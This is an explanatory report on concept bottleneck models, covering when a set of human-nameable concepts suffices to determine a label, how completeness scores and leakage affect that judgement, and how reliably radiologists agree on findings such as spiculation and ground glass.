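# Whether real-world tasks have a valid set of human-understandable concepts, and how to test a proposed set

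## What a concept set is and what would make one valid

A concept bottleneck model is a machine learning model that first estimates a fixed list of properties that people can name, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Researchers have built such models mostly for images, including medical ones, and less often for text tasks, such as classifying the tone of reviews. They design the models this way so that a person can read the list and see what the answer is based on. But the model can only be as good as its list, and it is not obvious that every task has a good list.

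The best-known example is the grading of knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint wears down. Radiologists grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, looking for findings such as bone spurs, a narrowed space between the bones, and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone near the joint. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict ten such findings from an X-ray and then predict the grade from those findings. They used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it.

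Each finding here is a *concept*, a property of an input that people can name and check. The ten findings form the *concept set*, the fixed list of concepts through which the model has to decide. The grade is the *label*, the final answer the model must give. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept more strictly, as a description and a set of examples that determine each other. The set contains every example that fits the description, and the description contains everything in the chosen vocabulary that holds for all the examples. So a model output named "bone spur" represents that concept only if it picks out the same X-rays that a radiologist would.

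### How the two steps work

Let x denote the X-ray, c the list of concept values and y the grade. The model is f(g(x)). The function g turns the image into ten numbers, one per finding, and the part of g that estimates a single finding is a *concept detector*. The function f computes the grade from these ten numbers alone. An *unrestricted model* predicts y from x without a concept set in between.

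Both functions learn from X-rays for which radiologists have supplied the findings as well as the grade. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of training them. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' findings. In sequential training, it learns from the detectors' estimates, including their errors. Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising the error on the grade plus λ times the error on the findings, where the developer sets the weight λ. If λ is small, the detectors' estimates can depart from the radiologists' findings whenever doing so makes the predicted grade more accurate.

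Concept values can be yes/no or graded. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour, in their second task, identifying bird species from photographs, whereas the knee findings come in degrees. Detectors usually produce a number on a continuous scale even for a yes/no concept, and its meaning is not always clear. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that a middling value can express uncertainty or partial presence. A 0.6 for "bone spur" might mean a probable spur or a small one. A value near zero can mean weak evidence, definite absence or no information at all.

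Even in the knee study, a textbook case, the available data shaped the concept set and, to some extent, the label. The study's radiologists scored most findings only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset has zeros for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs, for example, can mean either that the patient had none or that nobody scored them. As a result, the findings could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They also dropped eight of the eighteen available findings, including cysts, because almost no X-rays showed them and the detectors could not learn them.

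An *intervention* replaces a concept value predicted by the model with a corrected one and lets the model predict again. Suppose a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image. She sets that value to zero, f runs again on the corrected list, and the grade may fall. Her correction changes a number inside the model but nothing in the knee, so the concept need not cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause arthritis. If swelling accompanies severe arthritis, correcting a wrong swelling value can still improve the predicted grade.

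Developers who suspect that their list is incomplete sometimes add a *side channel*, a path by which information reaches the label without passing through the named concepts. This can restore accuracy, but it can also make corrections to the concepts less effective. If the radiologist deletes the bone spur from the list, the spur may still influence the grade through a side channel from the image, so her correction may not have the effect she expects.

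### Where the idea came from and why people want it

Computer vision researchers were using human-understandable concepts to classify images by 2009. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images. They described each of 50 animal classes by 85 attributes, such as shape and colour, collected over 30,000 images, and trained on only some of the classes. They could then use attributes to match an image to a class that was not in the training data. Unrestricted neural networks soon became more accurate than such systems, and use of the approach shrank to settings with few training examples. Koh and colleagues revived it in 2020 with deep networks and reported accuracy close to that of unrestricted models. In their survey, Knab and colleagues counted two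 papers on such models from 2020 and fifty from 2025, and over 80 per cent of the papers they covered deal with images alone.

People want such models so that they can check, correct and debug predictions. If a model grades a knee as severe, a radiologist can compare the findings behind the grade with the X-ray. She can also correct a finding and get a new grade without retraining anything. If the grade is wrong, a developer can investigate whether a detector misread the image or f combined correct findings badly, which is hard to establish in an unrestricted model.

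Another advantage of a concept set is that it can limit what influences a model's output. A set that contains only bone and joint findings should prevent a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray from affecting the grade. The stamp can still affect it if it tends to appear with bone spurs in the training data, because the bone spur detector can then learn to respond to the stamp. Koh and colleagues also do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

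### Five questions about validity

All of these benefits depend on a valid concept set, and the field has no agreed test for one. Knab and colleagues found no standard procedure even for checking that detectors respond to the concepts they are named after. The five questions below are a working division made for this report, not taken from the literature.

1. Is the set sufficient for the label? *Sufficiency* means that, once one knows the true concept values, the input tells nothing more about the label. In symbols, p(y | x, c) = p(y | c). Two X-rays with the same ten findings must then have the same chance of each grade, whatever else differs between the pictures.
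2. Can people label the concepts reliably? If two radiologists look at one film and disagree about the spur, a detector has no firm target to learn and an intervention has no agreed correct value.
3. Does the model use the concepts in their stated meaning? A value called "bone spur" can follow bone spurs fairly well and carry other information about the image besides, a fault known as *leakage*.
4. Would independent efforts arrive at the same set? Two hospitals that start from scratch might draw up lists with little in common. Both lists could work, but neither would have much claim to be *the* concepts of the task.
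5. Do people decide better with it? A radiologist with the ten findings on screen ought to catch more of the model's errors than one who sees only the grade. Knab and colleagues report that user studies are scarce and often ask whether the concept names mean something to users, which is a much easier test.

A set can pass some of these and fail others. For example, if a model must predict whether a knee is grade 3 or above, a set containing only the concept "this knee is grade 3 or above" is useless, even though it is sufficient by construction and exactly as reliable as the label.

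Sufficiency is also different from accuracy. If the findings leave it open whether a knee is grade 2 or grade 3, and nothing else in the image would settle it, the set is sufficient even though the model will make mistakes. A set that lacks something that matters only in rare cases is insufficient, even though average accuracy stays high. The definition also concerns true concept values, whereas a working model has only estimates. A model that uses a sufficient set with poor detectors can therefore be less accurate than an unrestricted model, and leaky detectors can make an insufficient set look complete.

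### Labels that concepts define and labels that outside facts fix

Much of the evidence on these questions means different things depending on where the label comes from. Some labels are defined by the concepts. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade is close to this kind, as the usual version of the scale shows. Alarcón Perico, Camacho Uribe and colleagues (2024), in *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*, set it out as follows:

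| Grade | Findings on the X-ray |
|---|---|
| 0 | No narrowing of the joint space, no reactive changes |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possible small bone spurs at the joint edge |
| 2 | Definite bone spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate bone spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 | Large bone spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity of the bone ends |

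The true findings nearly determine the grade, so they are almost guaranteed to be sufficient. It would be odd if a model restricted to them did much worse than an unrestricted one.

"Nearly" is a sizable qualification, though. According to Alarcón Perico and colleagues, Kellgren and Lawrence never specified in their 1957 paper which findings make up each grade, and later authors have used at least five different descriptions. The table is full of vague words like "possible" and "some". It also lists deformity of the bone ends at grades 3 and 4, but none of the ten findings that Koh and colleagues kept corresponds to it.

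Alarcón Perico and colleagues propose a tighter definition that scores each compartment of the knee separately and names findings that suffice for each stage. For example, narrowing of less than half the joint space is enough for stage 2. When six evaluators applied the new rules to 210 knees, their agreement was moderate at best, averaging 0.51 to 0.56 depending on the compartment, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Since the rules state which findings suffice, much of the remaining disagreement is presumably about whether a knee shows those findings. A definition can therefore nearly settle which findings are sufficient without ensuring that people label them reliably.

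Other labels are fixed by an outside fact. A dermatologist can describe a mole by its colour and border, but a biopsy decides whether it is cancer, and the result doesn't depend on the terms the dermatologist uses. The star rating a writer gives with her own restaurant review is similar. Two reviews may both praise the food and complain about the service, yet one writer gives four stars and the other gives two. If the wording of the reviews could have shown which was which, then "food good, service slow" was not a sufficient description. How often this happens has to be measured from data.

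The same ten findings almost define the answer when the task is to predict the knee's grade, but they are a hypothesis when the task is to predict how much pain the patient reports. A good result on the first task shows that detectors can recognise bone spurs and narrowing, but it gives little evidence about whether the findings account for pain. Some tasks fall in between. For example, a sentiment label that hired readers assign by overall impression is a human judgement, but no list of aspects defines it.

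### Two opposed expectations

One view is that valid concept sets are common, at least in professional work. Doctors have to write reports, teach students and justify decisions to colleagues, and over time this has produced shared vocabularies. For example, the World Health Organization recognised the Kellgren-Lawrence scale as the standard for knee osteoarthritis in 1961, according to *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*. Koh and colleagues expect their method to suit medicine because medical tasks are often "normatively defined" by standard concepts. For tasks without standard concepts, they suggest asking people. They cite earlier work in which crowdworkers compared pairs of examples and named the differences. The resulting concepts helped models to recognise a painter or detect a deceptive review.

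A real-world task may have no valid set of human-understandable concepts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that neural networks are "in no way constrained to use human-like concepts". Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Researchers extracted concepts from it that do not occur in human games and taught them to expert players. The experts could follow the new concepts but had trouble learning those that clashed with their own ideas of good play. Human experts may not rely on nameable concepts either. A clinician can recognise a disease at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards, and those reasons may not be what she based her judgement on.

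Some recent medical evidence supports the sceptical side. *Glyph* (2026) examined features inside an imaging model called Merlin that were statistically linked to future disease, and tried to interpret them automatically from the matching radiology reports. This worked for 52.5 per cent of the image features, compared with 88.6 per cent of features derived from the report text. The gap suggests that the model relies partly on things radiologists do not routinely write down. But when radiologists looked directly at images for the features that had failed the automatic test, they could identify a meaning for many of them, so the gap does not show that these things have no name.

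The two expectations need not conflict, because an unrestricted model may solve a task in a way unfamiliar to humans even when a short list of findings would have solved it equally well. They can conflict when an outside fact, rather than a human definition, determines the label. The Kellgren-Lawrence definition settles what counts as grade 3, so no system can improve on it. But a system can predict biopsy results better than dermatologists, and the information it uses may lie outside any list they would write.

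## When concepts can determine the answer, in theory

A dermatologist's list of concepts for moles is sufficient if the photograph tells someone who knows every value on the list nothing more about the biopsy result:

p(y | x) = p(y | c)

Here x is the photograph, y is the biopsy result, and c is the list of true concept values, such as "irregular border: yes; more than one colour: no". p means probability, and the bar means "given". The left side is the chance of cancer that someone would calculate from the whole photograph if they used it perfectly, and the right side is the chance they would calculate from the list alone. The two must be equal for every photograph that can occur.

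The earlier form of the definition, p(y | x, c) = p(y | c), is equivalent as long as the photograph determines the concept values, because the list then adds no information beyond the photograph. The two forms can differ if the list includes facts from other sources, such as the patient's age.

In information theory, the same condition is written I(X;Y|C) = 0, where X is the input, Y is the label and C is the set of concept values, all of which vary from case to case. I(X;Y|C) is the average amount by which seeing the input reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the concept values. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the concept set is sufficient.

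### What an insufficient set costs

A model that receives only the true concept values must give the same answer for all inputs that share those values. Suppose two equally common kinds of mole have the same values for every concept on the dermatologist's list, but 90 per cent of the first kind are cancerous and only 30 per cent of the second. The concept model cannot tell them apart, so it does best by always answering "cancer", which is right in 60 per cent of cases. The best unrestricted model answers "cancer" for the first kind and "no cancer" for the second, and is right in 80 per cent of cases, a gap that no improvement to the concept model's second step can close.

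The loss doesn't always lower accuracy, though. If 60 per cent of the second kind are cancerous, both models predict "cancer" for every mole and are right 75 per cent of the time. But the concept model estimates every patient's risk at 75 per cent, when the true risks are 90 and 60 per cent. An insufficient set always makes the probabilities worse, but it lowers accuracy only if the missing information would change which label is most likely.

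*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the loss in probabilities. It measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities as one minus the sum of their squares, which is the chance that two independent draws give different labels. The average squared distance between the two models' probabilities then equals the uncertainty that remains after seeing the concepts minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the whole image. In the second mole example, this is 0.375 − 0.33 = 0.045. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image matters because some cases are ambiguous even to a perfect reader, and the concept set doesn't cause that ambiguity.

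### The completeness score

Few real sets will meet the condition exactly, so it is useful to measure how close they come. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the completeness score for this purpose. They wanted to judge explanations of networks that somebody had already trained. The score is

(best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

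To get the first term, Yeh and colleagues split the trained network in two at an inner layer. The first part turns an image into a long list of numbers, and the second part turns those numbers into a label. A concept is a direction in the space of these numbers, and an image's concept score measures how closely its numbers match that direction. Another function, g, estimates the inner numbers from the concept scores alone. The unchanged second part of the network then predicts the label from these estimates. The definition uses the best possible g, which nobody can compute, so they train a small neural network to use instead.

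Chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting it from the accuracy the concepts allow gives a score of 0 to a set that is no better than guessing, and dividing by the full model's margin over chance gives a score of 1 to a set that allows the same accuracy as the full model. For example, if a model that sorts X-rays into four grades is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing is right 25 per cent of the time and the concepts allow 77 per cent accuracy, the score is (77 − 25) / (90 − 25) = 0.8.

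This version of the score applies to one model. A set of concepts can score 1 even when the model is poor, because the concepts only have to recover that model's accuracy. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) also describes a version for a dataset, with no trained model to explain. In this version, the concept values are used to predict the label directly, and the label itself replaces the model's output, so the accuracy in the denominator becomes 100 per cent.

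The dataset version comes closer to testing whether a task has a sufficient set, but it penalises tasks with unpredictable labels. Suppose a perfect reader could tell a favourable restaurant rating from an unfavourable one only 80 per cent of the time, because some writers' star ratings can't be inferred from their reviews. Even a sufficient set then scores at most (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. A fairer test of sufficiency divides by the best available unrestricted model's margin over chance.

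With a single yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction, one can skip the training of g. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, code both as +1 and −1 and ask how well the concept recovers the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. They prove that the best accuracy is

½ + ½ × Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| × Pr(c = ℓ)

The sum runs over the two concept values ℓ. Pr(c = ℓ) is the share of inputs with that value, and E[h | c = ℓ] is the model's average output among them. The formula amounts to guessing the model's more common output for each concept value.

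Suppose 40 per cent of X-rays show bone spurs, and the model classifies 90 per cent of those as severe and 20 per cent of the rest. The average outputs are 0.8 and −0.6, so the best accuracy is ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84. The model's accuracy against its own outputs is 1, so the completeness score is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

The formula can also give misleadingly high scores when a disease is rare. Suppose a model outputs "healthy" for 90 per cent of inputs, regardless of the concept. The concept gives no information about the output, but always guessing "healthy" is still right 90 per cent of the time. If chance is set at 50 per cent, as in a coin toss, that accuracy gives a score of 0.8. A score of zero means "no information" only if chance is defined as the accuracy of the best guess made without any concepts.

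Feng and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. Being a cat is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient, since there are other breeds. They show that TCAV, an older and widely used measure of how strongly a model's output responds to a concept, is tied to necessity. A developer can therefore choose ten concepts that each matter to the label and still have a set that is far from sufficient to determine it.

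### Three concepts, one missing

How much a missing concept matters depends on how the concepts combine to determine the label. Suppose three yes/no concepts behave like independent tosses of a fair coin and completely determine the label. In one task, the label is their majority, which is yes if at least two concepts are yes. In the other, the label is their parity, which is yes if an odd number of concepts are yes. Yeh and colleagues use the parity task, with any number of concepts, to explain why they need a score for whole sets of concepts.

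| Concepts known | Majority: best accuracy | Majority: score | Parity: best accuracy | Parity: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| One | 75% | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Two | 75% | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| All three | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

When two of the three concepts are known, they agree half the time, and that settles the majority. When they disagree, the label depends on the third concept, so one can only guess. The accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%, so the score is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5. In the parity task, the label always depends on the third concept and is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the first two are, so the accuracy is 50% and the score is 0.

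Leaving out the same concept thus halves the score in one task and reduces it to 0 in the other. The listed concepts can be relevant even when the score is 0, because the set may be missing only one concept.

The majority column is also odd because the second concept adds nothing to accuracy. Someone who knows only that the first concept is yes should guess yes, and is right three times in four. If the second concept is no, both answers become equally likely, so yes is still as good a guess as no. The second concept does improve the probability estimates, and it reduces the missing information, I(X;Y|C), from 0.81 to 0.5 bits, but an accuracy-based score doesn't measure this. A developer who adds concepts one at a time, and keeps only those that raise accuracy, would stop too early on both tasks.

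Yeh and colleagues advise users who find a low score to label more concepts that might be relevant. The example suggests that users may have to add several before the score changes. This could matter in medicine. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues point to rules for diagnosing skin lesions that combine several criteria, and warn that choosing findings by the information each one adds can undervalue two findings that are informative only together. Pure parity is an extreme case, though. The knee findings are more like the majority task, since larger bone spurs and a narrower joint space both raise the grade.

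### Why a high score does not make a set valid

In the dataset version of the score, listing the label itself as a concept gives a score of 1. Less obvious versions of this are easy to miss. For example, a dermatologist might say that a mole "looks malignant." Adding that phrase as a concept could raise the score of any list for moles, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about why the model answered as it did.

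A set of concepts can also be complete even if people can't understand it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that if a network's activations can be rebuilt exactly from a set of concept values, those values are enough to recover the network's output. The proof doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, and Kůr and colleagues note that meaning needs a separate evaluation. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if concepts that make no sense to people score very high, the network may rely on things that are hard to explain. Even random features can score well if there are enough of them to preserve most of the input.

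Sufficient sets are also not unique. A radiologist can describe a knee by the width of the joint space on the inner side and on the outer side, or by the average width and the difference between the sides. Each description determines the other, so if one is sufficient, so is the other. But correcting "average width" is a different intervention from correcting "inner width", and the two descriptions give a reader different explanations. A sufficient set also stays sufficient when an irrelevant concept is added, and may stay sufficient when a redundant one is removed.

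Some methods use this redundancy. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a search for small subsets from which a model can reconstruct the other concepts. A subset counts as sufficient if the reconstruction is at least as accurate as the full model on both the label and the concepts. Because this test compares the subset only with the full list, a subset can pass even when the full list lacks something essential. By contrast, one theorem in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) assumes that a single set, ignoring the order of its concepts, beats every other set by a fixed margin. Two lists that word the same findings differently would violate that assumption.

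The score also depends on the predictor that turns concept values into labels. In the parity task, a flexible network given all three concepts can reach 100 per cent accuracy. A predictor that only adds up weighted concepts and applies a cut-off can reach at most 75 per cent, because no weighted sum can represent parity. The same complete set therefore scores 1 with the first predictor and at most 0.5 with the second. The definition uses the best possible predictor, so a weak one can only understate the score. Yeh and colleagues recommend a flexible class of predictors, such as deep networks, with accuracy estimated on validation data. But a flexible predictor needs enough examples, or it will memorise the ones it has and do badly on new ones.

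Finally, a score applies only to the mix of cases used to compute it. Suppose that in one hospital's data the first and third concepts of the majority task always agree. The first concept alone then determines the majority and scores 1. In a second hospital, where the two vary independently, the same concept reaches 75 per cent accuracy and scores 0.5. The first hospital could not have discovered this by collecting more of its own data.

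### Assumed more often than tested

Papers usually assume sufficiency. In their work on medical images, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues state as Assumption 1 that the label depends on the image only through its true concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, makes the same assumption but acknowledges that it can fail in practice, for example when the concepts are too restrictive for the labels. A proof can legitimately assume sufficiency, but the guarantees that depend on it do not carry over to a task where nobody has checked it.

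Several researchers think the assumption is usually false. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes that most concept models implicitly need I(Y;X|C) to be close to zero, and that real datasets typically don't meet this condition. Labelling many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to predict which ones a future task will need. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a similar point, arguing that when a task can be as complex as one likes, no limited list of concepts that people understand should be expected to capture all of it.

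These are plausible judgements, but neither paper proves them. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones, and infers that the concept sets lack information. The lower accuracy could also mean that the detectors make mistakes or that the final predictor is too simple.

The paper's experiment on bird species uses a deliberately shortened list of 22 concepts. A model limited to those concepts identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3 per cent. This shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its list is incomplete, but not that the lists people would normally use are incomplete.

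In a working model, the detectors' estimates can differ from the true concept values. A detector may miss a faint bone spur, and Nahiduzzaman and colleagues let theirs abstain when it is uncertain. This loss of information limits how well any predictor can do from the detectors' outputs, even when the concept set is sufficient. A correct label also doesn't show that the estimates were right. In Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' tests on five medical datasets, an average of 27.1 per cent of the correct diagnoses from the strongest comparison method relied on at least one wrong concept value.

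Estimates can also carry more information than the true values, because of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues demonstrated this with images whose generating factors are all known. The task was to name an object's shape from a concept set that left out the object's position along two axes. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9 per cent of the time, which misleadingly suggested that the concept set was sufficient. When they penalised the model strongly enough for storing anything beyond the concepts, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

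This affects how to test a set. After the independent training that Koh and colleagues describe, the second step's accuracy on true concept values is evidence about the set, but high accuracy after joint training may reflect leakage.

### What theory can settle

Counting alone can rule out some sets of concepts. Seven yes/no concepts allow only 128 combinations, so they cannot separate 200 labels. The 22 concepts in the bird experiment allow more than four million, so a lack of combinations did not limit that model's performance.

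Theory can also bound how much a set of concepts misses. Kůr and colleagues show that the error of the best predictor using the concept values is at most L times the error in reconstructing the network's internal activations, where L measures how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a small change. The bound is valid but loose. In a standard image classifier, the error after reconstruction was only about a quarter of the bound at one layer and a tenth at another. The bound also applies only to a trained network's behavior, so it cannot show that the concepts are enough to determine the disease itself.

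The definition suggests a direct test of whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the task, using cases that have identical true concept values but different labels. If a model that also sees the input can predict which label each new case of this kind will have, the set is insufficient. Different labels alone don't show this, because the label may be partly unpredictable. In practice, one can train two predictors, one on the true concept values and one on those values plus the input, and compare them. Almudévar and colleagues use such a pair of predictors to estimate how much unwanted information a model's internal values contain.

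The test can refute sufficiency but cannot confirm it. If the second predictor does no better, the set may be sufficient, or the predictor may be too weak or have too little data to reveal what is missing. Theory cannot settle the question either, because p(y | x) for X-rays or reviews is an empirical fact about patients and writers. Unless the concepts nearly define the label, as they do for the knee grade, mathematics alone cannot rule out that ten concepts are sufficient or guarantee that a thousand would be.

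The test also needs true concept values, but in most datasets the available values are labels that people assigned. If those labels are wrong, the input can improve predictions just because it contains information about the correct values, making a sufficient set of concepts look insufficient.

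## How reliably people and models label concepts

Collecting concept labels takes a lot of work, because labelling n inputs for m concepts requires n × m judgements. CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, has 11,788 images and 312 attributes, so labelling it fully takes about 3.7 million judgements. SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images, has 3,230 images and 48 findings, so it takes only about 155,000, but medical experts have to make them. Both figures double if a second person labels everything to check the first.

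Two ways to save money on labeling also affect what the labels mean. One is to describe classes instead of images. Lampert and colleagues needed 50 × 85 = 4,250 values for their animals, because every zebra shared one description. Another is to use language models to annotate concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that newer methods do this to save money.

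A longer list of labels is also more likely to contain an error. If each label is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a list of ten findings would be fully correct for about 60 per cent of X-rays, and a list of 112 attributes would be fully correct for about 0.3 per cent of bird photographs.

### The datasets that researchers use

Because labels are expensive, most researchers reuse a few existing datasets. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets that appeared most often. They marked which datasets had noisy labels, missing labels or subjective concepts. Labels are noisy if annotators made errors or were uncertain, and missing if nobody recorded some values, for example because a bird's legs were out of sight.

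| Dataset | What the model predicts | Inputs | Concepts | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | Yes | Yes | – |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | Yes | – | Yes |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | – | – | Yes |
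| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OAI | Severity of knee osteoarthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Unknown | Yes | – |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | – | – | Yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant rating | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DTD | Texture of a material | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | – | – | Yes |

All ten datasets have at least one of the problems, and eight have subjective concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that nobody designed these datasets for training models on concepts, so it is unclear which concepts matter to the task, how noisy the labels are and whether the set of concepts is complete. The field also depends heavily on one dataset, CUB, which 72 of the 123 papers use.

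Concepts with a dash under "subjective" in the table may still have unreliable labels. The knee findings have a dash there, but the six evaluators in Alarcón Perico and colleagues' study reached only moderate agreement when they graded knees by similar findings.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to check a concept's reliability is to have two people label the same inputs independently and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading when the concept is rare. Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans and each reports spiculation, meaning spikes around the edge of a nodule, on 10 of them. They both report it on 5 scans and both report none on 85, so they agree on 90 per cent of the scans. But if each had picked 10 scans at random, they would still have agreed on 82 per cent on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

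Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each radiologist had reported spikes on 50 scans and they had again agreed on 90 per cent, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

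In *Interobserver variability in high-resolution CT of the lungs*, two observers independently noted every pattern they could identify in 126 examinations. They agreed on 80 per cent of examinations about "ground glass", a hazy area in the lung, and on 80 per cent about intralobular lines, which are very fine lines. Yet kappa was 0.44 for ground glass and only 0.28 for the lines. The published counts imply that both observers reported intralobular lines in 7 examinations and only one did in another 25, so anyone training a detector for these lines would have more disputed examples than undisputed ones.

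### Which findings specialists agree on

In the same study, kappa was 0.93 for a normal lung, 0.85 for "tree-in-bud" nodules, which form a branching pattern, and 0.81 for honeycombing, a cluster of small air-filled cysts. So the same two readers can label some concepts very reliably and others poorly, even on the same images.

Other studies show a similar spread. *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules* gives the average agreement between pairs of readers on features of hazy or partly hazy lung nodules. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* measures agreement on emergency department chest X-rays with a coefficient called W. *Considerable interobserver variation calls for unambiguous definitions of thyroid nodule ultrasound characteristics* uses AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa.

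| Images and measure | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT patterns (kappa) | Normal lung 0.93; tree-in-bud nodules 0.85; honeycombing 0.81 | Ground glass 0.44; intralobular lines 0.28 |
| Subsolid lung nodules (raw percentage) | External retraction 95%; pleural retraction 89%; bubble lucency 86% | Aspect of the ground-glass part 53%; type of well-defined margin 47% |
| Chest X-rays (W, left and right side) | Pneumothorax 0.72 and 0.71 | Suspicious nodules 0.39 and 0.42 |
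| Thyroid ultrasound (AC1) | Types of calcification 0.80; composition 0.80 | Back wall cystic figures 0.48 |

The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the rows use different measures. Readers seem to agree more about features with a distinctive shape or position, such as tissue pulled towards a nodule or air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax), than about features that vary by degree and need a cutoff, such as how hazy an area is or how sharp an edge looks.

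This is only a tendency, and the same term can score higher in one study than in another. In *Value of CT features for predicting EGFR mutations and ALK positivity*, two observers agreed on spiculation for 782 of 827 tumours (95 per cent), but kappa was 0.61. In *CT features associated with EGFR mutations and ALK positivity*, observers agreed on 130 of 135 (96 per cent), and kappa was 0.92. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 86 per cent in the larger study and 52 per cent in the smaller one. The readers were about equally consistent, so the gap in kappa comes mostly from how evenly the tumours were split between spiculated and smooth. Kappa for spiculation was 0.95 in *A CT-based deep learning model for preoperative prediction* and 0.87 in *CT prediction of malignancy in part-solid pulmonary nodules*.

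These four studies measured agreement before predicting something else, and their kappas are mostly high. The lower values in the table come from studies that focused more on disagreement itself. Readers in a prediction study may have agreed on definitions beforehand, or its designers may have chosen features that were easy to judge. A developer who finds an agreement score of 0.95 for spiculation in such a study can't assume that radiologists at another hospital will agree as closely.

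How well people agree on a label can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* reports how well two radiologists agreed on whether 14 lung nodules had grown. Kappa was 0.70 when growth meant an increase of at least 25 per cent in volume, 0.28 when the radiologists judged by eye, and 0.05 when growth meant an increase of more than 1.5 mm in diameter. With so few nodules, the margins of error are very wide, and in a larger set of 115 nodules the kappa for judging by eye was 0.59. Still, a concept set that lists "nodule has grown" without defining it leaves open which of these concepts it contains.

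Specialists don't always agree with their own earlier labels either. In *Observation Variation in Ultrasonography Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, physicians with at least six years of experience in thyroid imaging reached only moderate to substantial agreement with their own earlier readings. Readers can dispute many cases even when a concept's kappa is excellent. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, three radiologists judged whether nodules had an even density, with a kappa of 0.85 between readers. Between two readings, they changed their own labels on 60, 45 and 32 nodules, and they disagreed with one another on 179. They settled those 179 by consensus, and a dataset that stores only the consensus label doesn't show which nodules were disputed.

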